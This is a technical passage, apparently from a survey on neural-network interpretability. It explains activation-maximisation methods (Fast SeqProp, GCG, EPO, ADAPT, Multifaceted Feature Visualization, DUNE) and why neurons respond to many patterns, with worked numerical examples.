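Starting from equal weights, the search raises the weights of A and C together and ends with half of each, where the activation is 2. Rounding to either letter halves the activation to 1. The single letter with the highest activation is G, but the search has reduced its weight to almost zero.

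The softmax also slows the search. The derivative of a weight p with respect to its own underlying number is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once one letter dominates a position, the search can hardly replace it, even if another letter would be better.

### Fast SeqProp

Linder and Seelig's method, Fast SeqProp, gives the network only discrete sequences. At each step it draws a letter for every position according to that position's current weights, and passes the one-hot sequence to the network. A random draw has no useful derivative, so the method uses the derivative of the softmax instead, a substitution called a straight-through approximation.

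Their earlier method, SeqProp, already did this but was slow, because the numbers that determine the weights grew large and uneven. Fast SeqProp rescales these numbers at every step. For each letter, it subtracts the average over all positions and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a factor γ and adds an offset, which the search also adjusts. A larger γ makes the draws less random. If one letter has a rescaled value of 1 and the other three have 0, the letter's probability is 0.48 when γ is 1 and 0.98 when γ is 5. γ grows when the gradient supports the letters that are already favoured, so the search moves from varied sequences to small adjustments.

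In the example above, sampling would reveal that half A and half C is a poor choice, because every letter drawn would give an activation of 1. It would not necessarily lead the search to G, because the gradient at A is (1, 3, 1.5, 0), which wrongly suggests that C would be much better. Keeping the best sequence drawn gives some protection. *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, which uses Fast SeqProp to design regulatory DNA, averages over 20 sequences at each of 300 steps, then draws 20 more at the end and keeps the one with the highest score.

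Linder and Seelig tested Fast SeqProp on five networks that predict properties of DNA or RNA. On three of them, it did at least as well after 200 updates as the older methods did after 20,000. When they maximised the predicted binding of the protein CTCF, the resulting sequence contained four CTCF binding sites, consistent with known biology. The ranking of such methods depends on the time allowed. *AutoNovo* (2026) ran Fast SeqProp and two other design programs, Ledidi and AdaBeam, for 30 minutes on ordinary processors and ranked them differently from an earlier benchmark that ran for eight hours.

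A high score may also reflect the network's errors. Linder and Seelig designed enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and checked them with a second network not used in the search. The median score was 3.5 on the first network and 0.43 on the second, which gave some designs high scores and others low ones. Adding a prior, which penalised sequences to which a generative model assigned low probability, lowered the first median to 3.25 and raised the second to 0.55.

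### Mixtures of words

Bäuerle and Wexler tried a similar relaxation on BERT, with each position holding a weighted mixture of token embeddings. They divided the logits that set the weights by a temperature, which they lowered during the search to gradually force each mixture towards one token. They started from sentences that already activated the neuron strongly, and the search often failed to improve on them.

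In one run, the search could change only a single word, and the whole vocabulary was then tested at that position. The best word was "hands", but the falling temperature had nearly eliminated it early, when the mixture still contained many tokens. The search ended with a choice of three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. The word "for" strongly activated another neuron, but none of its nearest neighbours in embedding space was among the 30 best words. A gradient is of little use if the activation is high at one token and low all around it. The neurons may also be part of the problem, since *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reports that individual BERT neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

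### Testing substitutions

Substitution methods treat the gradient as a forecast and check it. In the DNA example, with A at the position, the gradient gives these forecasts:

| Replacement for A | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| C | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| G | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| T | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Choosing the candidate with the best forecast would give C and no gain, but running the network on the two best candidates would lead the search to choose G. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) also tests candidates by running the model, but on text. A token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by a matrix, so one backward pass gives a forecast for every token in the vocabulary at every position. GCG draws candidates from the tokens with the best forecasts, runs the model on them and keeps the best.

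The resulting prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, therefore added a measure of fluency and called their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt t it maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λH(t),

where f is the activation and H is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens, with p the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Natural text has a low cross-entropy. Because the best value of λ varies from neuron to neuron, the program uses several at once:

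1. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and sets eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, it computes the gradient and lists the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. It makes 32 copies of each prompt and replaces one token in each copy with a token from these lists.
4. It runs the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, it keeps the copy with the highest L, and one copy may win for several values.
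5. Every 30 rounds it picks a λ at random, keeps the best prompt for that value and discards the rest, to help the search escape from local maxima.

A search of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. It produces a trade-off curve (a Pareto frontier), made up of prompts for which no other prompt found is both more fluent and more activating. Four points on the curve for one neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, were:

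| Cross-entropy | Activation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.41 | 0.13 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and |
| 4.05 | 2.60 | Books™ is the newest hit on TV, streaming online or |
| 4.54 | 3.03 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
| 8.97 | 3.62 | UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA |

Of these four prompts, the second has the highest L when λ is 1, and the last has the highest when λ is 0.1. Passages of 12 tokens from the model's training text average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the first three prompts are about as predictable as ordinary text. Fluent prompts can produce most of the activation for this neuron, and the unreadable last prompt activates it only slightly more.

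Thompson and colleagues also ran the search 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example". The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single unlucky run could have missed what the neuron responds to. The better runs found misspellings and combinations such as "ie example, if", which would be hard to find in a collection of text. At a cross-entropy of 4, the synthesised prompts activated this neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens. But when the target was a random direction in the model's activations and the prompts had to be reasonably fluent, scanning 100 million tokens of text did slightly better than EPO.

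Changing one token at a time seriously limits the search. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one leaves a broken word, which is less fluent and may not activate the neuron any more strongly. The search therefore rejects each change, even when making both together would help. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this in *ContextBench* by rewriting larger parts of the prompt. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o uses the current prompts to propose new ones every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation and some random others, and a second language model fills in the rest. EPO-Inpainting achieved a higher activation than plain EPO on 60 per cent of the targets, and EPO-Assist did so on 57 per cent.

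### ADAPT

The targets in these tests were latents of a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large set of learned directions, called latents, with only a few active at a time. A latent tends to respond to a narrower range of inputs than a neuron.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, found that the starting prompt strongly affected the result, so their method first looks for good starting prompts with a beam search, which needs no gradients. The search begins with single tokens and repeatedly adds tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, at the end or in the middle, keeping the 30 most activating prompts each time. The method runs three of these searches separately and passes the best prompts to the main search.

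In each of 25 rounds, the main search either makes gradient-guided substitutions, as GCG does, or takes replacements from the language model's predictions. Each of the three groups keeps its two best prompts, and the remaining places go to the candidates that have improved most on their group's previous best. Without this rule, small variations of one prompt could soon fill the population. A fluency penalty increases gradually, so it hardly restricts the early search.

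Activations of different latents are not directly comparable, so Cardoso and colleagues compared each prompt with the strongest known examples from a text collection. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the top example. The activation rank is the prompt's place among the top 15 examples, from 1 (stronger than all of them) to 16 (stronger than none). If the top three examples activate a latent at 40, 35 and 30, a prompt at 36 has a ratio of 0.9 and a rank of 2.

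ADAPT was tested on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. It achieved a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the latents, EPO on 78.6 per cent, and beam search alone on 84.0 per cent. Its mean activation ratio matched or exceeded that of every other method in all six layers. GCG was the best of the older methods in the early layers but fell slightly behind beam search in the last ones, which supports combining the two.

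EPO may have done poorly partly because Cardoso and colleagues ran it for only 50 rounds, against 300 in the original work, and split the search among different levels of fluency, whereas GCG had six separate attempts at the highest activation. Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of 205 latents from Gemma and Llama models, but they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excluded most of GCG's output. GCG therefore seems better for finding the highest activation, and EPO for finding a high activation in readable text.

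Cardoso and colleagues also examined why the gradient-guided search stalls. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best forecasts, substitutions ranked near the bottom were about as likely to help as those near the top, although the largest gains were mostly near the top. The forecasts were also too low for many useful tokens, mainly punctuation and formatting. On 50 mostly difficult latents, GCG runs from the same starting prompt typically differed in final activation by 20 per cent of the top example's value. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of cases.

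On these latents, adding a moderate fluency penalty to GCG did not make its prompts easier to interpret, and larger penalties lowered the activation. Three people rated how clearly the prompts for 60 latents showed the pattern each latent detects, using a five-point scale. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. For GCG, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645), whereas Nguyen and colleagues found no such relationship for their images. However, one of the raters was an author, and the authors wrote the explanations that the raters used to judge the prompts.

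## Why one neuron responds to many different patterns

Very different inputs can activate a unit equally strongly, for several reasons.

The unit may detect a single concept that comes in several forms. An image classifier's "grocery store" score has to rise for shelves of fruit and for a shopfront seen from the car park, because the training photographs for that class include both. Each form is called a facet of the unit.

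The unit may also be invariant to some property of the pattern, such as its position, orientation or size, meaning that its response changes little when that property changes. For example, moving an ostrich from the left edge of a photograph to the right edge changes many pixels, but a good classifier gives both images a similar ostrich score.

Finally, a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated patterns. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

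It is not always clear whether a neuron is polysemantic or detects one broad concept. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found a neuron in CaffeNet's sixth layer that responded most strongly to images of turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. It could be polysemantic or a detector of "something underwater". They applied two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels, but neither settled the question.

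### Superposition

One proposed cause of polysemantic units is that a layer has to represent more concepts than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Bağcı and colleagues credit to Elhage and others (2022), the network then stores concepts as overlapping patterns of activity, and each unit takes part in several of them. Two units could represent three concepts like this:

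| Concept in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 |
| Ocean | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 responds to both dogs and oceans, and unit 2 responds to both violins and oceans. The next layer can still distinguish the three concepts if each image contains only one. But a faint dog and a faint violin in the same image could activate both units at 0.7, just as an ocean does, and the next layer could not tell the difference. The arrangement therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

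A polysemantic neuron is not enough to show that a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) mentions other possible causes, including noise during training.

### When several peaks prove an interaction

Suppose that an input consists of n features, each absent (0) or present (1), and call an input a peak if no change to a single feature raises its score. An additive score has the form

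f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Adding feature i changes this score by wᵢ, whatever the other features are. If no weight is zero, the only peak is the input that contains every feature whose weight is positive and no feature whose weight is negative. A search can reach this peak from any other input by changing the features that differ from it, one at a time and in any order, and the score rises at every step.

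A second peak therefore proves that the score is not additive, unless the peaks have the same height. An additive score can have tied peaks if a weight is zero, because several inputs then share the highest score. Two peaks of different heights prove that at least one pair of features interacts, meaning that it has a non-zero mixed difference for some setting of the others. Otherwise each feature would have the same effect everywhere, and the score would be additive.

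Features can also interact when a neuron has only one peak, as the AND function shows. Exact AND gives (0,0) the same score as (0,1) and (1,0), so we break the tie by adding 0.1 for each feature present. The scores for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are then 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.2. The mixed difference is still 1, but (1,1) is now the only peak. Adding either feature always raises the score, and raises it more when the other is present.

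Evolutionary biologists have studied the same problem, with genotypes as inputs and fitness as the score. They call the function from genotype to fitness a fitness landscape. In *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011) proved that a landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis, an interaction in which two changes each lower the score on their own but each raises it once the other is in place. XOR, with its two separate peaks, is an example.

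Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) outline the proof in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign*. Of all the routes between two peaks that change one feature at a time, they take the one whose lowest point is highest. If v is that lowest point, and u and u′ are the inputs just before and after it, then u and u′ differ in two features, so a fourth input, w, is also one change away from each. If w scored higher than v, a route through w would have a higher lowest point, which would contradict the choice of route. So u and u′ both score higher than v and w, which is a reciprocal interaction.

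Saona and colleagues extended the result to show that n peaks require at least n − 1 reciprocal interactions, counting each set of four inputs separately. In their example with three features, the inputs (1,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) score 3 and all others score less. These three inputs are peaks, and by their definition there are three reciprocal interactions, one more than the minimum.

Even a reciprocal interaction does not guarantee a second peak, because a third feature can offer a way round. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) describes such detours, and the following scores provide an example:

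| a | b | Score without c | Score with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Without c, a search at (0,0) is stuck, because adding either a or b alone lowers the score to 0. With c, there is only one peak, and the search can reach it by adding c, then a, then b, and then removing c, which raises the score from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that a landscape with very many features can have a single peak even when almost any randomly chosen pair of features interacts reciprocally. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) finds that landscapes with similar shares of reciprocal interactions can have very different numbers of peaks, and suggests that clustered interactions produce more. So although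 finding two peaks is good evidence of an interaction, we can infer little about the number of peaks from knowing that features interact.

### Applying the result to neural networks

The proof by Poelwijk and colleagues assumes that no single change leaves the score the same. Many units break this assumption because they output exactly 0 for a wide range of inputs. *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations* shows that, when such ties occur, a landscape can have several peaks and no reciprocal pair. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 if three features are all present or all absent, and 0 otherwise. It has two peaks, but varying two features while holding the third constant reaches only one of them. The features still interact, since the mixed difference is 1. Measuring the activation before the unit sets negative values to zero would avoid many of these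 ties.

The result also requires each feature to have only two values. A unit might respond to a pixel that is very dark or very light but not to a grey one, which would give it two peaks without any interaction between pixels. To apply the argument to images, the experimenter has to define features such as "dog present" and "violin present".

Peaks do have an advantage over interaction scores. They don't depend on the output scale, because rescaling the outputs with an increasing function keeps them in the same order.

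A unit can also respond to several patterns without having several peaks. If dogs and violins each add to a polysemantic unit's activation, its only peak is an image with both. This may be why a synthesised image sometimes looks like a collage. Separate peaks occur only if the patterns conflict, for instance when the dog and the violin have to occupy the same part of the image.

Invariance to position doesn't necessarily create separate peaks either. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if a motif is present on the left of a DNA sequence, on the right, or both, and 0 otherwise. This is the OR function, whose mixed difference is −1, so the two positions interact. But a search can move from one position to the other without lowering the output, by adding the second copy of the motif before removing the first, so the inputs that give the maximum output are all connected.

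### Multifaceted Feature Visualization

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a separate picture for each facet of a unit. They suspected that an ordinary search for "bell pepper" produces muddled pictures because nothing determines which kind of pepper to draw, so one part of the image may develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one. Their method, Multifaceted Feature Visualization, chooses the starting images accordingly:

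1. Collect images that should activate the unit. For a class score, these are the roughly 1,300 training images of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images or patches that activate it most, from a set of 50,000 images.
2. Run each image through the network and record the activations of a late layer, a list of 4,096 numbers. For a hidden unit, use the activations of its own layer.
3. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together.
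4. Divide the resulting points into k clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Nguyen and colleagues used k = 10.
5. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 images nearest its centre.
6. Run gradient ascent from each average image, with jitter and a total-variation penalty.

The method uses standard gradient ascent, so the variety in its results comes from the starting points. Random starting points tend to miss some of the neuron's facets, as the next section explains.

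On CaffeNet, the method produced images of red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups. For "movie theater" it produced rows of seats and the outside of the building, by day and by night, and for "bow tie" it produced ties on people and on cats. Some "grocery store" images looked so much like rows of fruit that the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. Many training photographs in that class show mostly produce, so the images reflect a real ambiguity in the labels.

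Nguyen and colleagues also blended two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started the ascent from each blend. The result usually resembled one facet or the other rather than a mixture, as one would expect if the facets were separate peaks. This doesn't prove that they are separate, because jitter and the penalty also shape the search, and the search may stop before it reaches a peak.

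The starting image did not always determine the facet. Ascent from a stuffed or sliced pepper produced a whole pepper. The neuron may never have learned to associate the stuffing with peppers, or the search may reach whole peppers from a wider range of starting points. For one hidden neuron, ascent from a white photocopier and from a truck produced the same yellow dog. The number of clusters, k, is therefore not a count of the neuron's facets. The experimenter chooses k, and the clusters group the photographs before any ascent.

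The kind of variety also changed with depth. Nguyen and colleagues noticed no facets in the first two layers. From the third layer, the pictures for one neuron differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In later layers they differed in the number of objects, and then in the kind of scene, such as an ostrich's face or two ostriches in the distance. Nguyen and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not measure the trend.

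### Counting the classes behind each neuron

Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the variety of images that activate each neuron in the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier. For each neuron, she took the 100 images that activated it most and counted how many came from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. By this measure, a neuron is single-faceted if all 100 images come from one class and multi-faceted if they are spread over many classes.

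Sadeghi compared neurons using a score that divides a measure of how evenly the images were spread over the classes by a measure of how concentrated they were. The average score was 0.53 and the highest was 0.63. Scores were higher in the early layers, and the share of single-faceted neurons grew with depth.

This need not contradict Nguyen and colleagues, who saw more facets in later layers, because the two studies measured different things. Edges occur in photographs of nearly everything, so an edge detector's top images can come from dozens of classes even though the patches that activate it look alike. Sadeghi's measure would rate it as highly multi-faceted, while Multifaceted Feature Visualization would produce much the same edge from every starting image. Sadeghi's measure could also miss facets. A "grocery store" output that responds to both shelves and shopfronts would be rated single-faceted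 if all its top images came from one class.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar tried to avoid such errors by combining three measures. For each channel of ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and converted each patch to a list of numbers with CLIP. They then sorted the patches into between two and five clusters and calculated:

- how compact and well separated the clusters are;
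- how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images;
- how clearly CLIP prefers one text description for each cluster over the next best.

They compared each value with values from randomised data to convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three numbers. A channel at chance on all three gets 0.5³, or 0.125, and a channel needs high numbers on all three to score near 1.

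In the network's last block of layers, a real channel had a 98.7 per cent chance of scoring higher than randomised data, compared with 94.0 per cent in the previous block. The last block's median score was also higher than the previous block's 75th percentile. One high-scoring channel responded to column-like structures in 54 per cent of its top patches and to foliage in the rest. A lower-scoring channel responded consistently to dog faces.

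To randomise the data for the first measure, Gupta and Kumar rotated all the patches' numerical representations together, which preserves every distance between them. The separation of the clusters should therefore not change, apart from small differences between clustering runs, and the calibrated value should stay near 0.5. It is hard to see how this procedure could produce the perfect discrimination they report for this measure in the last block. The rankings were also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the original ranking, and replacing CLIP's text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 between the old and new values of the third measure.

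Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters matter by replacing the most activating patch in an image with other patches, for ten high-scoring neurons. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it, which supports the claim that the clusters contain the right features. But a patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered it. This is unexpected if the neuron responds strongly to both patterns, though the new patch may have fitted badly with the surrounding image.

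Even a reliable index of this kind would not distinguish unrelated concepts from facets of one concept. Gupta and Kumar designed the third measure partly to capture distinctions such as "dog faces" and "dog legs", which most people would see as two parts of a dog.

### DUNE

DUNE, a method from Bağcı and colleagues, looks for different patterns in a unit's incoming connections. Before the nonlinear function is applied, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. If dogs and oceans activate the unit through different units in that layer, it should be possible to divide the weights between a dog subunit and an ocean subunit.

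Suppose a unit's activation is a = 2q₁ + 3q₂ + q₃, where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are activations in the previous layer. A dog produces (3, 0, 1) and an ocean produces (0, 2, 1), so a = 7 for both. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (6, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 6, 1) for the ocean. DUNE computes these contributions for the inputs that activate the unit most, then clusters them with a method that also chooses the number of clusters. Each cluster corresponds to a subunit. If a weight's contribution is clearly larger in one cluster than in the others, DUNE assigns the weight to that cluster's subunit. Otherwise, it divides the weight between subunits. Here the dog subunit becomes 2q₁ + 0.5q₃ and the ocean subunit becomes 3q₂ + 0.5q₃.

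| Input | Dog subunit | Ocean subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Ocean | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits' values add up to the original value for every input, including inputs outside the clusters. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs the activations only approximately.

Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. In the table, coherence measures how similar each unit's top images are, and predictability measures how well a description of a single concept predicts the unit's activation over the whole image set. Accuracy measures how often a classifier that uses the reconstructed activations is correct. The two middle rows show variants of the sparse autoencoder.

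| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Matching Pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
| Archetypal | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

The arithmetic guarantees the unchanged accuracy, so only the coherence and predictability scores are informative. They suggest that many of the original units combined patterns that reach them through different connections. When three vision-language models rated coherence instead, DUNE came second to a simpler decomposition called Semi-NMF, whose accuracy was only 78.3 per cent. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures are indirect, and that subunits of different neurons may duplicate each other.

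DUNE doesn't show that the patterns it separates are unrelated. Shelves and shopfronts are related, but they presumably also activate a "grocery store" unit through different connections, so DUNE could separate them too.

The weighted sum is additive in the previous layer's activations, so those activations do not interact at this step. If an experimenter could set each of them freely between two limits, the sum would have a single peak, ties aside. Any interactions between parts of the image come from earlier nonlinear layers, which also restrict the combinations of activations that an image can produce. Ascent on hidden channels, covered later, uses this difference between the image and the inside of the network.

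### Channels and autoencoder features in a diffusion model

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared raw channels with sparse-autoencoder features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They expected the autoencoder's features to be less polysemantic and therefore easier to visualise.

A diffusion model forms an image by removing noise over many steps, and a feature may behave differently at different steps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore selected up to three steps at which each feature was most often among the strongest, and ran a separate search for each step. Each search changed the model's compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. It started from an image the model had generated while they amplified the feature, because random starts produced only noise.

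| Target | Normal activation | Highest in search | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | 3–5 | 14.3 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur |
| Raw channel 1214 | 2.5–3.5 | 11.7 | Butterfly shapes at one step, noise at others |
| Autoencoder feature 9984 | 3–4 | 10.6 | Diagonal strokes |

The search raised the activations of both raw channels far above their normal range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that it found artificial maxima of polysemantic channels. However, feature 9984 also reached about three times its normal maximum, and its images were consistent across steps and random seeds. We therefore cannot determine whether a unit is polysemantic from an activation outside the normal range.

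The mixed images also fit more than one explanation. The real images that activated channel 25 most were all of animals, including dogs, cats and bears. The channel could be combining unrelated features, or it could respond to animals in general. A search that adds eyes and paws in different places would produce much the same picture in both cases.

Feature 9984 shows why varied examples can also mislead. The real images that activated it most had no object or texture in common, so someone looking only at their subjects might have called the feature polysemantic, but they all had a composition running from the top left to the bottom right. The starting image probably did not supply this pattern, because amplifying the feature produced grey-beige images without a clear diagonal. But Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all the images by eye, in one layer of one model. They also used different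 penalties for raw channels and autoencoder features, so some of the difference in clarity between the two may come from the search settings.

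## Why repeated optimisation misses patterns

One way to look for a neuron's other facets is to restart the search from a new random image. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that different starts often converge to similar pictures, as Erhan and colleagues had found with nine starts per unit. This may mean that the neuron has only one facet, but a search can also keep returning the same picture when there are several.

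### Basins of attraction

Activation maximisation is a non-convex problem, so the activation may have several separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs the peak uphill from its starting point. All the starting points that lead to one peak form its basin of attraction.

The two-pixel network used earlier to illustrate gradient ascent can show how unequal basins may be. Its activation was a = 2h₁ + 3h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the norm of the image was 1, so every image is a point on a circle. We now add a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, −x₂ − 0.99), with a weight of 1,000. With small steps and starts spread evenly around the circle, the searches end as follows:

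| End of the search | Activation | Share of starts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 4.24 | 50.0 |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 35.2 |
| (0, −1) | 10.00 | 4.5 |
| No movement from the start | 0.00 | 10.2 |

The highest peak has the smallest basin, because h₃ is zero unless the image lies within about 8 degrees of (0, −1). Nine random starts would all miss this peak 66 per cent of the time.

The result in the last row comes from the function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU. When z is negative, the unit is off, meaning its output is 0 and stays 0 after any small change in z, so the gradient is also 0. In a tenth of the starts, all three hidden units are off and the search cannot move. Measuring the chosen unit before its own ReLU doesn't help, because the earlier hidden units are still off. From most starts, h₃ is off and contributes nothing to the gradient, no matter how much it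 would add to the activation if it were on.

Basins also depend on the search method. *Feature Visualization* notes that adjusting the waves that make up an image, instead of its pixels, enlarges some basins and shrinks others without moving the peaks. The share of starts that reach a facet therefore depends on both the neuron and the search method.

### Near-invariant units

A search can also miss patterns when there is only one peak. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain orientation and width, whatever their phase (the position of the light and dark bands). Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, studied a mathematical model of such a cell whose response was at least 80 per cent of its maximum at every phase. Four of six searches from random noise ended at the single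 most activating image.

Someone looking at that image would conclude that the cell detects stripes in only one exact position. More restarts would hardly correct this mistake, because ascent moves away from the other phases, even though they activate the cell almost as strongly.

### Priors that favour one facet

With a penalty, the search maximises a(x) − λR(x), whose peaks may differ from those of the activation a(x) alone. For example, if a "grocery store" unit responds equally to a smooth pile of fruit and a finely detailed shopfront, a total variation penalty makes the objective higher for the fruit.

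| Image | Activation | Penalty | Objective, λ = 0.25 | Objective, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of fruit | 10 | 1 | 9.75 | 9 |
| Halfway between | 6 | 4 | 5.00 | 2 |
| Shopfront | 10 | 9 | 7.75 | 1 |

Both images can be peaks with the weaker penalty, but with the stronger one the shopfront scores lower than the halfway image, so a search that starts at the shopfront can move away from it.

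A generator can also narrow the results. Nguyen and colleagues found that images from DGN-AM, a generator method from 2016, resembled the nine real images that activated each unit most. Those nine images may all show the same facet.

### Blends of facets

The muddled pepper pictures that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid can persist however many more optimisation steps are run. Suppose that an image has two halves, that a red or green pepper in either half adds 5 to the activation, and that matching colours add another 2. Two red peppers or two green ones score 12, and one of each scores 10. The mixed image is a local maximum because the green pepper has to pass through brown, which adds only 1, to become red, so the score would fall to 6 before rising to 12.

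If each half settles on a colour at random, half of the searches end in a blend. With four regions, only 2 of the 16 combinations have a single colour, so seven in eight searches end in a blend. An interaction between the regions causes this. For the two halves, the mixed difference is 12 − 10 − 10 + 12 = 4. Restarts would produce many varied pictures here, but few would show either facet clearly.

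Maximising a whole channel can have a similar effect, because the image has to activate the same filter at every position. Cadena and colleagues describe a unit that responds to a circular pattern with rays pointing away from it. When they maximised the channel's average activation over all positions in a larger image, the result looked like a field of slanted edges.

### The arithmetic of restarts

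If a search reaches a facet with probability p, then n independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a neuron has three facets, which the search reaches with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Runs | Chance of missing the second facet (%) | Chance of missing the third facet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 90 |
| 32 | 5 | 72 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37 |
| 299 | practically 0 | 5 |

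A 95 per cent chance of seeing the third facet therefore requires 299 runs. For small p, the number of runs is about 3/p, so a facet with a probability of 0.001 requires about 3,000.

By the same formula, agreement between a few runs is weak evidence that there is only one facet. If 28 per cent of starts led to other facets, nine runs would still all show the main facet about 5 per cent of the time. Disagreement between runs is more informative, and it can also point to interacting features.

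A facet that no start can reach has p = 0, so more runs will not find it. Random images may make this more common than one would expect, because they are alike in overall properties such as average brightness. If each of the 154,587 numbers in a CaffeNet image is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average brightness nearly always lies between 0.498 and 0.502. A hidden unit that needs a mostly dark image to switch on would be off at practically every start.

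### The diversity term

*Feature Visualization* proposes searching for several images at once and rewarding them for being different. The method first computes a Gram matrix for each image, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_(x,y) A_i(x,y) A_j(x,y),

where A_i(x,y) is the activation of channel i at position (x,y). It then writes the entries of each matrix as one long list, vec(G), and adds this diversity term to the objective:

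C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖].

Here a and b are two of the images, each treated as a list of numbers. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the lists are orthogonal.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, and every activation is 0 or 1. In the first image both channels are active on the left, and in the second both are active on the right. Their Gram matrices are identical, with 1 in all four entries, so the similarity is 1. In a third image, one channel is active on the left and the other on the right. Its matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and its similarity to the first is 2/(2√2), or 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of channels but gives no reward for moving the same pattern elsewhere.

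The article applies this to a unit in GoogLeNet whose ordinary picture had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Real images supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. For another unit, the diversity term produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars.

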